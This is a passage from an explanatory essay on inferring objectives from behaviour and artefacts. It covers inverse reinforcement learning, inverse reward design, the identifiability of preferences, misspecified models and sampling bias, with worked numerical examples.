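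A weight of zero could mean that Alice did not care about the vase or that there was no evidence either way. A single best estimate cannot distinguish these cases, but the full posterior would have, because without evidence the probability would have been spread widely over positive and negative weights. Shah and colleagues wrote a version of the program that sampled the posterior, but they averaged the samples. In early tests it was slower and noisier than the main program, so they did not pursue it. They suggested that later work could use the posterior to make the robot cautious or to decide what to ask Alice.

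### When the past is uncertain

Shah and colleagues then repeated the tests without giving the program Alice's starting state. It treated every starting state as equally likely, and the robot succeeded in all the worlds, including the one with the far-away vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase became evidence that she cared about it.

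This evidence can be weak. Suppose there are four equally likely starting points, and Alice would have broken the vase from only one of them if she did not care about it. The probability of an intact vase is 1 if she cared and 0.75 if she did not, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.33. Even this is enough to make a robot avoid the vase if it has no reason to prefer the route through it. But if Alice started in the far corner, her behaviour provided no evidence about vases, and the robot did the right thing because the program considered starting points she had not used.

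Some of the program's inferences were also weaker when it didn't know the starting point. The basket might already have contained an apple or two, in which case Alice had picked fewer herself and probably wanted them less. The program therefore gave apples a smaller weight, though the robot still harvested them. When the program knew Alice's starting point, it had wrongly concluded that she slightly liked carpets, because the few routes she might have taken usually crossed one. With more routes to consider, this error almost disappeared.

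The program also has to assume how long Alice had been acting. If it assumes only one or two steps, almost any goal could explain her actions. If it assumes too many, it still infers correctly what she wanted to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it underestimates how much she wanted the things she was trying to get, since picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests little interest in apples. An archaeologist could make the same mistake by overestimating how long people had occupied a site.

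People want some things that they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Their method can't infer this preference, because it learns only from conditions that someone's actions explain.

### From grid worlds to simulated robots

It is only practical to add up every past in very small worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, therefore sample some plausible pasts instead. Their program, Deep RLSP, repeats three steps:

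1. It simulates backwards from the observed state to find out what the agent might have done.
2. It goes to the beginning of each simulated past and simulates forwards, using an agent that pursues the current guess at the reward function.
3. It gives more weight to features that are commoner in the backward simulations and less to those that are commoner in the forward ones.

If the current guess is that someone wanted to break a vase, the agent in the forward simulations breaks it. The backward simulations start from an intact vase, so the program reduces the reward for breaking it.

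The program no longer needs a handwritten list of features. A neural network learns them separately from examples of movement, by compressing and reconstructing descriptions of states. Lindner and colleagues did not learn the features from the observed state itself, because one state contains too little information. The program might conclude that the agent wanted exactly that state and nothing else, which is like claiming that a thief wanted exactly the jumble of shoes he took.

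They tested the program on simulated bodies, including a pendulum and a two-legged figure called a cheetah. First they trained an agent on the true reward function, then gave the program one or more states from its behaviour. They also tried a much simpler method, which assumed that the observed state was good and rewarded states like it. The table gives the average scores after seeing one state:

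| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Rewarding similar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |

The simpler method did better at running, which suggests that a single state of a running body contains most of the relevant information, but it failed with the pendulum. Deep RLSP's average of 303 comes from three runs and has a standard error of 299, so probably one run went well and the other two failed. The states included joint speeds, which a photograph of the cheetah would not show.

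Simulating the past was more useful for unusual skills. Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from one state of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. The simpler methods produced nothing similar. Deep RLSP needed 50 states of the cheetah in mid-jump to match the original jump closely. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the balancing state was more informative because the joints were moving slowly, so the cheetah was unlikely to be in the middle of a flip.

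Deep RLSP still produces one reward function rather than a posterior. It also needs a simulator and assumes that a single agent produced the observed state, although several people with different aims have usually shaped a real room. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his room. An observer might wrongly conclude that he likes it messy.

### A written objective as an artefact

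*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. The reward function is therefore another artefact from which the observer has to infer her objective, taking into account the circumstances in which she wrote it.

In their example, an engineer is building a robot that has to reach a target. She expects only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours quick routes and discourages crossing grass. The robot later comes across lava, which she never mentioned. If it follows the reward function literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

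Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour she would like in the setting she has in mind:

P(written reward | true reward, expected setting) is proportional to exp(β × expected true score of the resulting behaviour in that setting)

Here β represents how good the designer is at writing reward functions. To find the posterior, the observer multiplies this by the prior for the true reward and divides by Z(true reward), which adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions the designer could have written:

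P(true reward | written reward, expected setting) is proportional to P(true reward) × exp(β × expected true score) ÷ Z(true reward)

Suppose three candidate rewards agree about dirt, grass and the target, but give lava a score of −10, 0 or +10. The expected setting contains no lava, so the robot would behave the same way there under all three. They therefore have the same likelihood, and the reward the engineer wrote leaves the prior probabilities for lava unchanged. If she had tested the robot near lava and still left it out of the reward, the omission would have been much stronger evidence that she did not mind it.

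People interpret language in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that the others are not, because the speaker could have said "all". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the designer, who chose one reward function from among many. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method requires the observer to know which reward functions were available and how the robot would behave under each. Jeon and colleagues' warning about unseen options also applies here, since an observer may not know which alternatives the designer considered.

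The exact posterior is hard to compute, because calculating Z means working out the robot's behaviour under every reward function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first uses only a sample of these reward functions. The second works out how the robot would behave under the written reward in the expected setting, and treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. It then applies the method for learning from demonstrations in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). The more the observer trusts the designer, the more of these imaginary demonstrations she includes.

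Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The expected maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed on the expected maps, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The written reward relied on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have produced the same behaviour on the expected maps. Because the robot treated both rewards as possible, it could go to a target that both sensors recognised.

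Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when there was no feature for lava and the robot had to work from 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. The task became much harder when the reward depended on a program that classified every patch as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target. The results show that the method can protect a robot from an omission in the written reward. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the written rewards at random or set them by hand, with no engineers taking part, so the experiment did not test whether real designers make mistakes in the way the formula assumes.

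### Planning for the average or for the worst case

The robot avoided lava partly because of how it used the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir had proved that an agent who wants to do as well as possible on average can simply act on the mean reward function. For any fixed plan, the total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for individual states, so:

average total reward of the plan = total reward of the plan under the average reward function

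Using only the posterior mean makes planning much easier, but two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same plan, even if one is far more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the uncertainty to affect the plan, so their robot samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the route with the best worst-case score across the sample.

Suppose a short cut across a patch of lava saves 3 points, and the lava is equally likely to score −10, 0 or +10. The average score for lava is zero, so a robot that uses the average will take the short cut, with an expected gain of 3 points. In the worst case the short cut loses 7 points, so a robot that plans for the worst case will go around the lava.

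The robot that uses the average is mistaken only if the prior is wrong. An observer who thought unfamiliar ground was more often deadly than valuable could replace −10 with −100. The average for lava would then be −30, and both robots would go round it. Worst-case planning can make up for a prior that underestimates disasters, but it also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that their robot would stay away from a giant pot of gold if the designer had not mentioned it, and expected that asking the designer further questions would be an important part of the solution.

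Worst-case planning also depends on where each reward function places its zero. Suppose two reward functions are possible:

| | Score for route A | Score for route B |
|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 3 | 1 |
| Second reward function | 0 | 1 |

The worst score is 0 for route A and 1 for route B, so the cautious robot takes B. If the observer adds 10 to both scores in the second row, B still scores one point higher under that reward function. But the worst scores are now 3 for A and 1 for B, so the robot takes A. The robot therefore needs a common reference point for comparing reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several and got the best results by giving the average features from the expected setting a score of zero. They thought the best choice would vary by situation.

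*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later paper on the same method, describes similar ways of being cautious, including choosing actions whose possible rewards vary little. None of them can protect the robot if the true reward function is missing from the candidates. Its prior probability is then zero, and the robot will plan for the worst of the wrong candidates.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

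Inverse reinforcement learning has since moved well beyond small grids. Bajgar and colleagues list uses in robotics, self-driving vehicles and route planning for Google Maps, but most of these systems produce a single reward function. Bajgar and colleagues argue for a posterior over reward functions instead, because several may explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited data, and because demonstrations are always limited. A posterior can also be used to choose the most informative further demonstration, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also takes this approach.

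The main obstacle has been computing time. Methods like Ramachandran and Amir's have to work out the best behaviour again and again as the reward function changes. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by starting with the Q* values, from which they can calculate the reward in one step:

reward for an action = Q* of the action − γ × expected Q* of the best action in the next state

The number γ, slightly less than one, is the factor by which a reward is discounted for each step it is delayed. A neural network estimates the average and uncertainty of each Q* value, and how the values vary together. The formula then turns these estimates into a posterior over rewards. An earlier method from 2021 was also fast, but it used a single estimate of the Q* values. According to Bajgar and colleagues, this made its posterior over rewards much too narrow.

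They report good results in grid worlds, a simulated lunar landing, motorway driving and two Atari games, and say that theirs is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels. But the method relies on approximations, including a bell-shaped distribution for the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir had noted that the posterior typically has several peaks, as it would if the traveller either loved trains or worked in one of the two towns. A bell-shaped distribution has only one peak, so it would not keep these explanations separate.

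Researchers who study planning and logistics call a closely related problem *inverse optimisation*. They assume that someone chose the best available decision under constraints, and try to work out how much weight that person gave to each consideration. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, calculate a posterior over these weights. From it they construct a 95 per cent *credible region*, a set of weights that contains the true ones with 95 per cent probability if the model is correct.

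Chan and colleagues consider two reasons why a decision might not look optimal. The first is that the person may have known exactly what she wanted but carried it out imperfectly, or an observer may have measured the result inaccurately. The second is that her priorities may have varied a little between decisions, although she made the best choice each time. A bridge that is slightly too thick could have been built by a clumsy mason or by one who was unusually worried about floods that year. Chan and colleagues use a different algorithm for each case and leave the observer to decide which one fits the data.

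The posterior provably concentrates on the true weights eventually if certain conditions hold. For an observer of artefacts, the most important condition is that circumstances vary enough for different weights to lead to different decisions. For example, a few bridges over different rivers might help the observer infer the weights, but more stone bridges over the same river would not.

In simulations, the credible regions contained the true weights in 93 to 99 out of every 100 trials. Doubling all the weights would not change the best decision, so Chan and colleagues treat the weights as a direction and measure their uncertainty as an angle. The table gives the average spread for one of the noise levels they tested, when the errors were in the decisions:

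| Decisions observed | Spread with linear constraints | Spread with quadratic constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43° | 11° |
| 100 | 26° | 9° |
| 200 | 14° | 6° |
| 500 | 6° | 5° |
| 1,000 | 3° | 4° |

With linear constraints, the possible decisions form a shape with flat sides, and the best one is usually at a corner. Many weights lead to the same corner, so 50 decisions still leave much uncertainty about the weights. The quadratic constraint gives the shape a smoothly curved boundary, where different weights lead to different points, so each decision gives more information about the weights.

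Other recent methods also give a range of answers. Chan and colleagues describe a 2024 conformal method that produces a set of plausible weights without modelling how the decisions arose, and work by Lu and colleagues (2025) that derives confidence intervals from how well different values fit the data. Chan and colleagues' own credible regions depend on having the right model of the errors. They tested each algorithm only on simulated data with the kind of error it assumes, so the results do not show how often the regions would contain the true weights if an observer mistook a mason's change of priorities for clumsiness.

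## Whether objectives can be separated from abilities

Chan and colleagues left the observer to decide whether an odd decision came from clumsiness or from a change of priorities. She often cannot tell from the decisions themselves. Suppose a workshop makes brooches to two designs, A and B, and chooses A 88 per cent of the time. With only two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap))

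The gap is the designer's score for A minus his score for B, and β is how reliably he picks the better option. Three quite different designers would choose A 88 per cent of the time:

| Designer | Gap | β | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers A and chooses reliably | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Strongly prefers A and chooses less reliably | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| Prefers B but systematically errs | −1 | −2 | 88% |

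The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap, and this product is 2 in every row. A negative β means the designer tends to choose whichever option is worse by his own standards. A false belief could have this effect. If he wants light brooches and wrongly thinks A is the lighter design, he will keep choosing the heavier one.

A thousand more brooches would let us estimate the 88 per cent figure more precisely, but all three designers would still be consistent with the data. An objective is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would single it out. Here, neither the strength of the designer's preference nor its direction is identifiable.

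The observer can infer more if she assumes something about the designer's ability or his objective. Dennett assumes competence and infers the purpose, while the characters in Yudkowsky's story assume that the senders' purpose is to teach and infer how intelligent they are. Sober would want independent evidence for either assumption.

### Objectives that lead to the same behaviour

Some ambiguity would remain even if designers never made mistakes. If a designer gives every outcome a score of zero, all his choices are equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with having no preferences. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes a reward of zero, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the observer, not the designer's behaviour.

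Other objectives differ only in ways that cannot affect the best choice, such as doubling every score or adding the same amount to each. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a less obvious change that is just as harmless when someone makes a series of choices. It gives every state a number, called its potential, and adds an extra reward to each move:

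extra reward = potential of the next state − potential of the current state

If the potential is height above sea level, a pilgrim gains a point for every metre he climbs and loses one for every metre he descends. Every route between two villages gives him the same extra total, the difference in their heights, so his choice of route cannot show whether these points are part of his objective. Apart from rescaling, no other kind of change to the rewards is guaranteed to leave the best choices the same in every environment.

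### Planners and rewards

Mistakes make the problem much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skills, biases and limitations. The observer sees only what the two produce together:

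planner(reward function) = behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so she has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. A builder's record of bridges that never fall down is therefore compatible with any objective.

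The same difficulty appears in the likelihood:

P(behaviour | reward) = the sum of P(planner) × P(behaviour | reward, planner) over all planners

This is like the average over goals and abilities that Sober said nobody could calculate for an unknown designer. The likelihood is undefined until the observer decides how probable the various planners are. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

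They also consider an observer who has to act for someone without knowing the reward function. Whatever she does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make her loss at least half the worst possible loss. Someone ordering a brooch for a friend whose taste is completely unknown has this problem. If she picks a design, she may get it exactly wrong, and if she tosses a coin, she should expect half the maximum loss.

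Three accounts of a bridge builder show how strange a compatible pair can be:

- He has no objective, and would build the same bridges whatever he wanted.
- At every moment he wants only to do what he in fact does, and he always does what he most wants.
- He dislikes everything he does, and always does what he most dislikes.

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like these degenerate. An observer can also reverse any sensible account. If the evidence fits a builder who wants strong bridges and plans well, it also fits one who wants weak bridges and plans in exactly the wrong way.

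### Why simplicity does not exclude the absurd accounts

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, might seem to rule out such accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, much as Solomonoff induction does.

A program that describes a planner and a reward function needs only a few more symbols to apply the planner to the reward function and produce the behaviour. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A program that produces the behaviour also needs only a few more symbols to describe any of the degenerate pairs, so these pairs are always among the simplest. For example, if the shortest pair took a million bits and the two conversions added 50 bits in total, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,050 bits.

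Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that an accurate account of a person is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and this bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account has to specify the size of every such bias in every situation. The degenerate accounts need none of this detail. In one of them, for example, a builder wants exactly what he does, so he has no mistakes to explain.

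Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an accurate account contains a lot of information that is not in the behaviour. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and most of their support for it is qualitative.

Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still favours the account in which the builder has no objective, because the planner then only has to calculate the behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate accounts, but a hybrid that treats the builder as indifferent in some situations and as wanting exactly what he does in others could still meet the requirement.

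### Whether the argument proves too much

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the same reasoning would stop anyone from discovering the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. A degenerate explanation would start with a void and have a single law that lists everything that ever happens. A few extra symbols could convert a program that produces the history of the universe into this explanation, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

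Kokotajlo also argued that Armstrong and Mindermann had made the wrong comparison. They showed that an accurate account of a person is complicated, but the person's behaviour is complicated too. Perhaps the shortest program for the behaviour combines the person's real objective with their real way of planning. The degenerate accounts would then have to contain that program plus a few extra symbols, so the accurate account would be the shortest.

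Armstrong agreed that the claim about degenerate pairs had much stronger formal support than the claim about accurate ones. He defended the second claim by comparing the accounts to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture and another into the same picture plus a detailed and largely unrelated one, the second file must be larger. Similarly, an accurate account has to produce both the behaviour and a detailed description of the biases. Kokotajlo thought this assumed the point in dispute, since the biases might follow easily from the shortest program for the behaviour. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but took the fact that no one had found a simple method as evidence against it.

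Armstrong said that physicists are trying to predict events, and that dividing a person's behaviour into preferences and rationality is a separate task. Kokotajlo answered that physicists need to separate laws from conditions to say what would have happened in other circumstances. Similarly, an observer needs to separate a builder's objectives from their abilities to say what the builder would have made with better tools.

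Kokotajlo seems right that the published argument leaves a gap. But he did not show that the accurate account is the shortest, and he suspected that simplicity alone would not be enough. The simplest explanation of human behaviour may have many parts that do not divide neatly into an objective and a way of pursuing it. People would still have to argue about which parts to count as mistakes.

Simplicity seems to help in some cases. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who apparently cares about the poor but gives little, conspicuously and ineffectively. She might care and have a separate failing that explains each of these facts, but it is simpler to suppose that she wants other people to think she cares.

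But simplicity does little to rule out the reversed builder. Suppose reversing both his objective and his planning adds three bits to the description. With a prior that halves for every extra bit, the ordinary account starts eight times as probable. Both accounts predict the same bridges, so the odds stay at eight to one however many bridges the observer sees. Most people are much more confident than eight to one that builders do not want their bridges to fall down, so they must be relying on something besides simplicity.

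### Seeing the same designer under different constraints

The observer can learn more if the designer's circumstances change. Suppose the price of bronze rises, which makes design A less attractive by one point. The three brooch designers would now behave differently:

| Designer | Gap after the price rise | P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers A and chooses reliably | 0 | 50% |
| Strongly prefers A and chooses less reliably | 1 | 73% |
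| Prefers B but systematically errs | −2 | 98% |

This works only because the table assumes that each designer counts the extra cost as exactly one point against A. If the designer with the strong preference counts it as two points against A, his gap also falls to zero and he chooses A half the time. The designer who errs also chooses A half the time if he likes paying more and counts the extra cost as one point in favour of A. The observer then still cannot tell the designers apart by their choices.

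However, all three would then be indifferent between the designs at the same price. The observer has learned how much extra cost cancels the apparent preference for A, whichever designer is the real one. Changes in circumstances can show how a designer trades one consideration against another, even if they do not show how strongly he feels about either or whether he makes systematic errors.

Research on inverse reinforcement learning has the same pattern. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes work by Cao and colleagues that narrows the possible rewards by combining behaviour from several environments. That work assumes the agent chooses imperfectly in a particular way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that more environments may not help if the observer knows nothing about how the agent errs.

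### Assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Simplicity cannot explain this agreement, so people must share other assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which objectives are likely.

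Psychology suggests some models of how designers fall short of their objectives. Most inference methods assume that people discount future rewards by the same proportion for each step of delay, but a good deal of evidence suggests that people are especially impatient about the near future. A builder might put off digging a drain every spring, always meaning to do it the next year. An observer who assumed steady discounting would conclude that he did not care about drainage, while one who allowed for procrastination might conclude that he did. Researchers have built similar models of people who are unusually averse to risk or who plan only a few steps ahead.

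An observer could also try to learn a designer's typical errors from data. In a 2019 project, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's way of planning separately from their goals, but met considerable practical difficulties. One version began by assuming that a person was nearly rational, then adjusted the planner to fit the person's behaviour, so it still relied on an assumption about ability.

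Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards would give him a better hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet, and two objectives that are exact opposites in this hand could explain why. She may want the money and have worked out that his hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better.

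If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimated Bob's chances from the cards or from his manner. But the observer would have to know what the parts of the program referred to, which would be much harder with a brain. Watching Alice when she already knew Bob's hand would also help, though the observer would still have to assume that Alice usually acts sensibly on what she knows.

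Corrections to an artefact can help separate its designer's objectives from his abilities. If a metalworker filled in one hole and drilled another beside it, the repair suggests which position he wanted. A single hole, even a perfect one, would not show whether he had aimed for that spot. The inference assumes that he made the correction to get closer to his objective, which is much easier to defend than assuming that he never missed.

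### Testing for optimality

Młynarski and colleagues treat the degree of optimality as something to find out. They start with a proposed objective for a neural system, written as a utility function, and give each possible setting of the system a prior probability:

P(setting | β) is proportional to exp(β × utility of the setting)

This is the Boltzmann formula again. Here, a β of zero means that nothing has optimised the system for that objective, and the question is whether the data support a higher value:

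test score = log(highest likelihood of the data for any β above zero ÷ likelihood when β is zero)

They simulate unoptimised systems to find out how high a score could arise by chance. A system can pass the test without being perfect, because evolution may still be improving it or may have stopped short of the best setting.

They illustrate the idea with an imaginary neuron that either fires or stays silent. The strength of the signal it receives falls into three clusters, for a predator, a prey animal and a mate, and its supposed objective is to convey as much information as possible about which is present. Four settings do this equally well, because the neuron can switch between firing and silence in either of the two gaps between the clusters, and can fire either above or below that point. The theory cannot predict which of the four settings a real neuron would have, but finding a neuron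 close to any of them would be evidence of optimisation.

An observer could apply the same test to a bridge. Suppose the builder could have built 100 different bridges for the same money, and the one he chose is the third strongest. If he had ignored strength and been equally likely to choose any of them, the chance of choosing one at least that strong would be 3 per cent.

As before, the result depends on how the observer lists the options, and Młynarski and colleagues note that their result can depend on the range of settings they consider. They also face the same ambiguity as in the brooch example, because β and utility appear only as a product. They therefore rescale utility so that zero is the average without any optimisation and one is the best possible. They test only positive values of β, which leaves out systems that consistently act against their own objective.

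*Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* extends the approach to a hypothetical case in which researchers look for the objectives, constraints and learning rules that would together produce every measured feature of a neural circuit. Because all three would be unknown, the researchers would again have to separate what the circuit is for from what limits it.

### Small errors in the observer's model

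Any assumption about how designers behave will be at least slightly wrong. A model that is wrong about how the evidence arises is *misspecified*, and an observer who uses a misspecified model can become confident of the wrong objective. Skalse and Abate ask whether a nearly correct model is enough to infer a nearly correct objective. Their paper combines and extends several earlier papers, including *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

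Skalse and Abate first need a way to measure how wrong an inferred reward function is. Comparing its scores directly with those of the correct function can be misleading. If stone scores 0.01 and timber 0, swapping the scores barely changes them but reverses the preference, while adding 1,000 to both changes them greatly but leaves the preference the same. Skalse and Abate therefore use measures linked to how much worse someone could do by following one reward function when the other is correct.

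They then examine three common models of behaviour. In the first, the agent always acts optimally. In the second, it follows the Boltzmann formula. The third gives the agent a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. This can describe people who avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin, such as a traveller who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections.

All three models tolerate some kinds of error. In the brooch example, an observer who thinks β is 1 when it is really 2 will overestimate how strongly the designer prefers A, but she will still know which design he prefers.

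Other errors are much more serious. Skalse and Abate find that even a slight mistake about how much an agent discounts the future, or about the effects of its actions, can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For example, a bridge that saves one point of repairs every year is worth 100 points if each year's delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, but only 50 if it multiplies it by 0.98. An observer who assumes 0.98 when the builder uses 0.99 will think the builder must value the yearly saving twice as much to justify the same expense.

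The error can also reverse the objective. Suppose a traveller gets one point for each day that he ends in a town and nothing for a day that he ends in a village. He multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each day of delay, so he goes to the town and stays there. An observer who assumes 0.98 might explain this with a different reward function: 981 points for moving to the town, −1,000 for moving back to the village, −19 for each day he stays in the town, and zero for each day he stays in the village. These numbers come from adding a large potential to the true reward, which would be harmless if she had the right discount. For a traveller who is already in the town, the totals are:

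| Plan | Total with 0.98 | Total with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the town | −950 | −1,900 |
| Move to the village for good | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The observer's reward function correctly predicts that he will stay if she uses her own discount, but implies that he wants to leave if she uses his. She could have avoided this particular mistake with a prior that favours small rewards, so the example shows how bad the error can be, not how bad it usually is. In experiments from 2021 that Skalse and Abate describe, wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

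An observer of artefacts is especially likely to misjudge the consequences of a designer's actions. Suppose a builder used elm for the posts under a bridge, and the observer thinks that elm soon rots in water. She will conclude that he did not care how long the bridge lasted. If elm lasts well when it stays wet, his choice may be evidence that he did care. In earlier work, Freedman and colleagues found that mistakes about which options were available can also be catastrophic.

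### Questions that do not require the separation

All three designers would choose A 88 per cent of the time, so an observer who only wants to predict the brooch workshop's next choice does not have to decide between them. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, in all three of their standard models, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment where she learned it. They cannot guarantee that the reward is still reliable in a new environment.

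Separating objectives from abilities matters more for helping the designer than for predicting what he will make. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up to the work on Occam's razor, distinguishes helping from Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which people treat something as a rational agent to predict what it will do. To satisfy someone's preferences, a helper also has to know which of that person's actions were mistakes. If the workshop makes systematic errors, making more of design A will reproduce its usual output but give the designer less of what he wants.

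Woan and Bayley treat the uneven spacing of the holes in the Antikythera mechanism's calendar ring as error, but the measurements cannot rule out a maker who wanted exactly that spacing and placed every hole where he intended. The estimated number of holes and the evidence for a lunar calendar would be the same in either case, so neither depends on separating the maker's objectives from his abilities. The distinction would matter to a restorer who wanted to complete the ring as its maker intended, because the restorer would have to decide whether to space the new holes evenly.

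## How much a small collection can support

Woan and Bayley could estimate the number of holes in the whole calendar ring from a fragment partly because nothing suggests that the makers spaced the missing holes differently. An observer with a few artefacts from one workshop similarly assumes that everything else it produced was like them. This can be a serious mistake if somebody selected the artefacts before they reached her.

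The *sampling frame* is the set of items from which the observed artefacts could have come. Someone who saw all 1,115 cores from Moore and Perston's random flaking would have little reason to think the stoneworker wanted handaxes. If a collector had kept only the 56 that counted as handaxes, the same person might well conclude the stoneworker made nothing else. Nineteenth-century collectors did something similar when they bought handaxes from gravel-pit workers and took little interest in the flakes.

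People's views on how much an observer can infer depend partly on the kind of evidence they have in mind. The characters in Yudkowsky's story receive every bit that the senders transmit, while archaeologists usually have to wonder what a collector left out.

### The size principle

In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths described how a few examples can strongly favour a narrow hypothesis over a broad one. Suppose a computer has chosen a rule that covers some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and it shows a player three numbers that fit: 60, 30 and 50. The rule might be "even numbers", which covers 50 numbers, or "multiples of ten", which covers ten. If the computer picks each example at random from the numbers that fit its rule, then:

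P(examples | rule) = (1 ÷ how many numbers the rule covers)^(number of examples)

A set of examples has zero probability under a rule that any of them breaks. There are 50 even numbers and 10 multiples of ten from 1 to 100, so one example that fits both rules favours multiples of ten by a factor of 5. Three such examples favour them by 5³, or 125, and six by more than 15,000. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this the *size principle*.

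The principle applies only if the examples come at random from whatever the rule covers, which Tenenbaum and Griffiths call *strong sampling*. Suppose instead that the player picks 60, 30 and 50 herself and the computer confirms that all three fit. In this case, called *weak sampling*, both rules predict three confirmations, so both have a likelihood of 1, and "multiples of ten" gains nothing from covering fewer numbers. To tell the rules apart, the player would have to try a number such as 48, which fits only one of them.

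The size principle also favours rules that fit too closely. "Exactly 30, 50 and 60" covers only three numbers, so its likelihood is 37 times that of "multiples of ten". Only its low prior probability counts against it. The same is true of the claim that a thief wanted exactly the jumble of shoes he took. The player had no reason to single out this set beforehand from the 161,700 possible sets of three numbers between 1 and 100, so a factor of 37 does little to make it plausible.

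People do not reliably follow the size principle. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that they followed it more often when they knew the examples were drawn from what the hypothesis covered, but still not consistently.

### Three hunting tools

Suppose an observer has three tools from one workshop, and all of them are for hunting. She considers two possibilities: the workshop made only hunting tools, or hunting tools were a tenth of its output. If every tool the workshop made was equally likely to survive and reach her, the likelihoods are:

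P(three hunting tools | only hunting tools made) = 1

P(three hunting tools | a tenth were for hunting) = 0.1³ = 0.001

The Bayes factor is 1,000. If she initially thought the two possibilities were equally likely, she should now be 99.9 per cent sure that the workshop made only hunting tools.

Now suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the tools came through a collector who kept only hunting tools. Such a collector would have left her three hunting tools whatever else the workshop made. If a tenth of its output was for hunting, the likelihood becomes:

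0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

The Bayes factor falls to 1 ÷ 0.1009, or about 9.9, and her confidence falls to about 91 per cent. Finding more hunting tools in the same collection would hardly help. With n tools, the factor is:

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ)

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at 0.1, so the factor cannot exceed 10. If the chance of a selective collector were 1 per cent, the limit would be 100. The three tools would be nearly as strong evidence as they first seemed only if that chance were well below one in a thousand.

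The tools also raise the probability that the collector was selective, from 10 to 18 per cent if she began with even odds on the workshop. If she later learned that the workshop had made all kinds of tools, that probability would rise to 99 per cent, because an unselective collector would be very unlikely to end up with three hunting tools.

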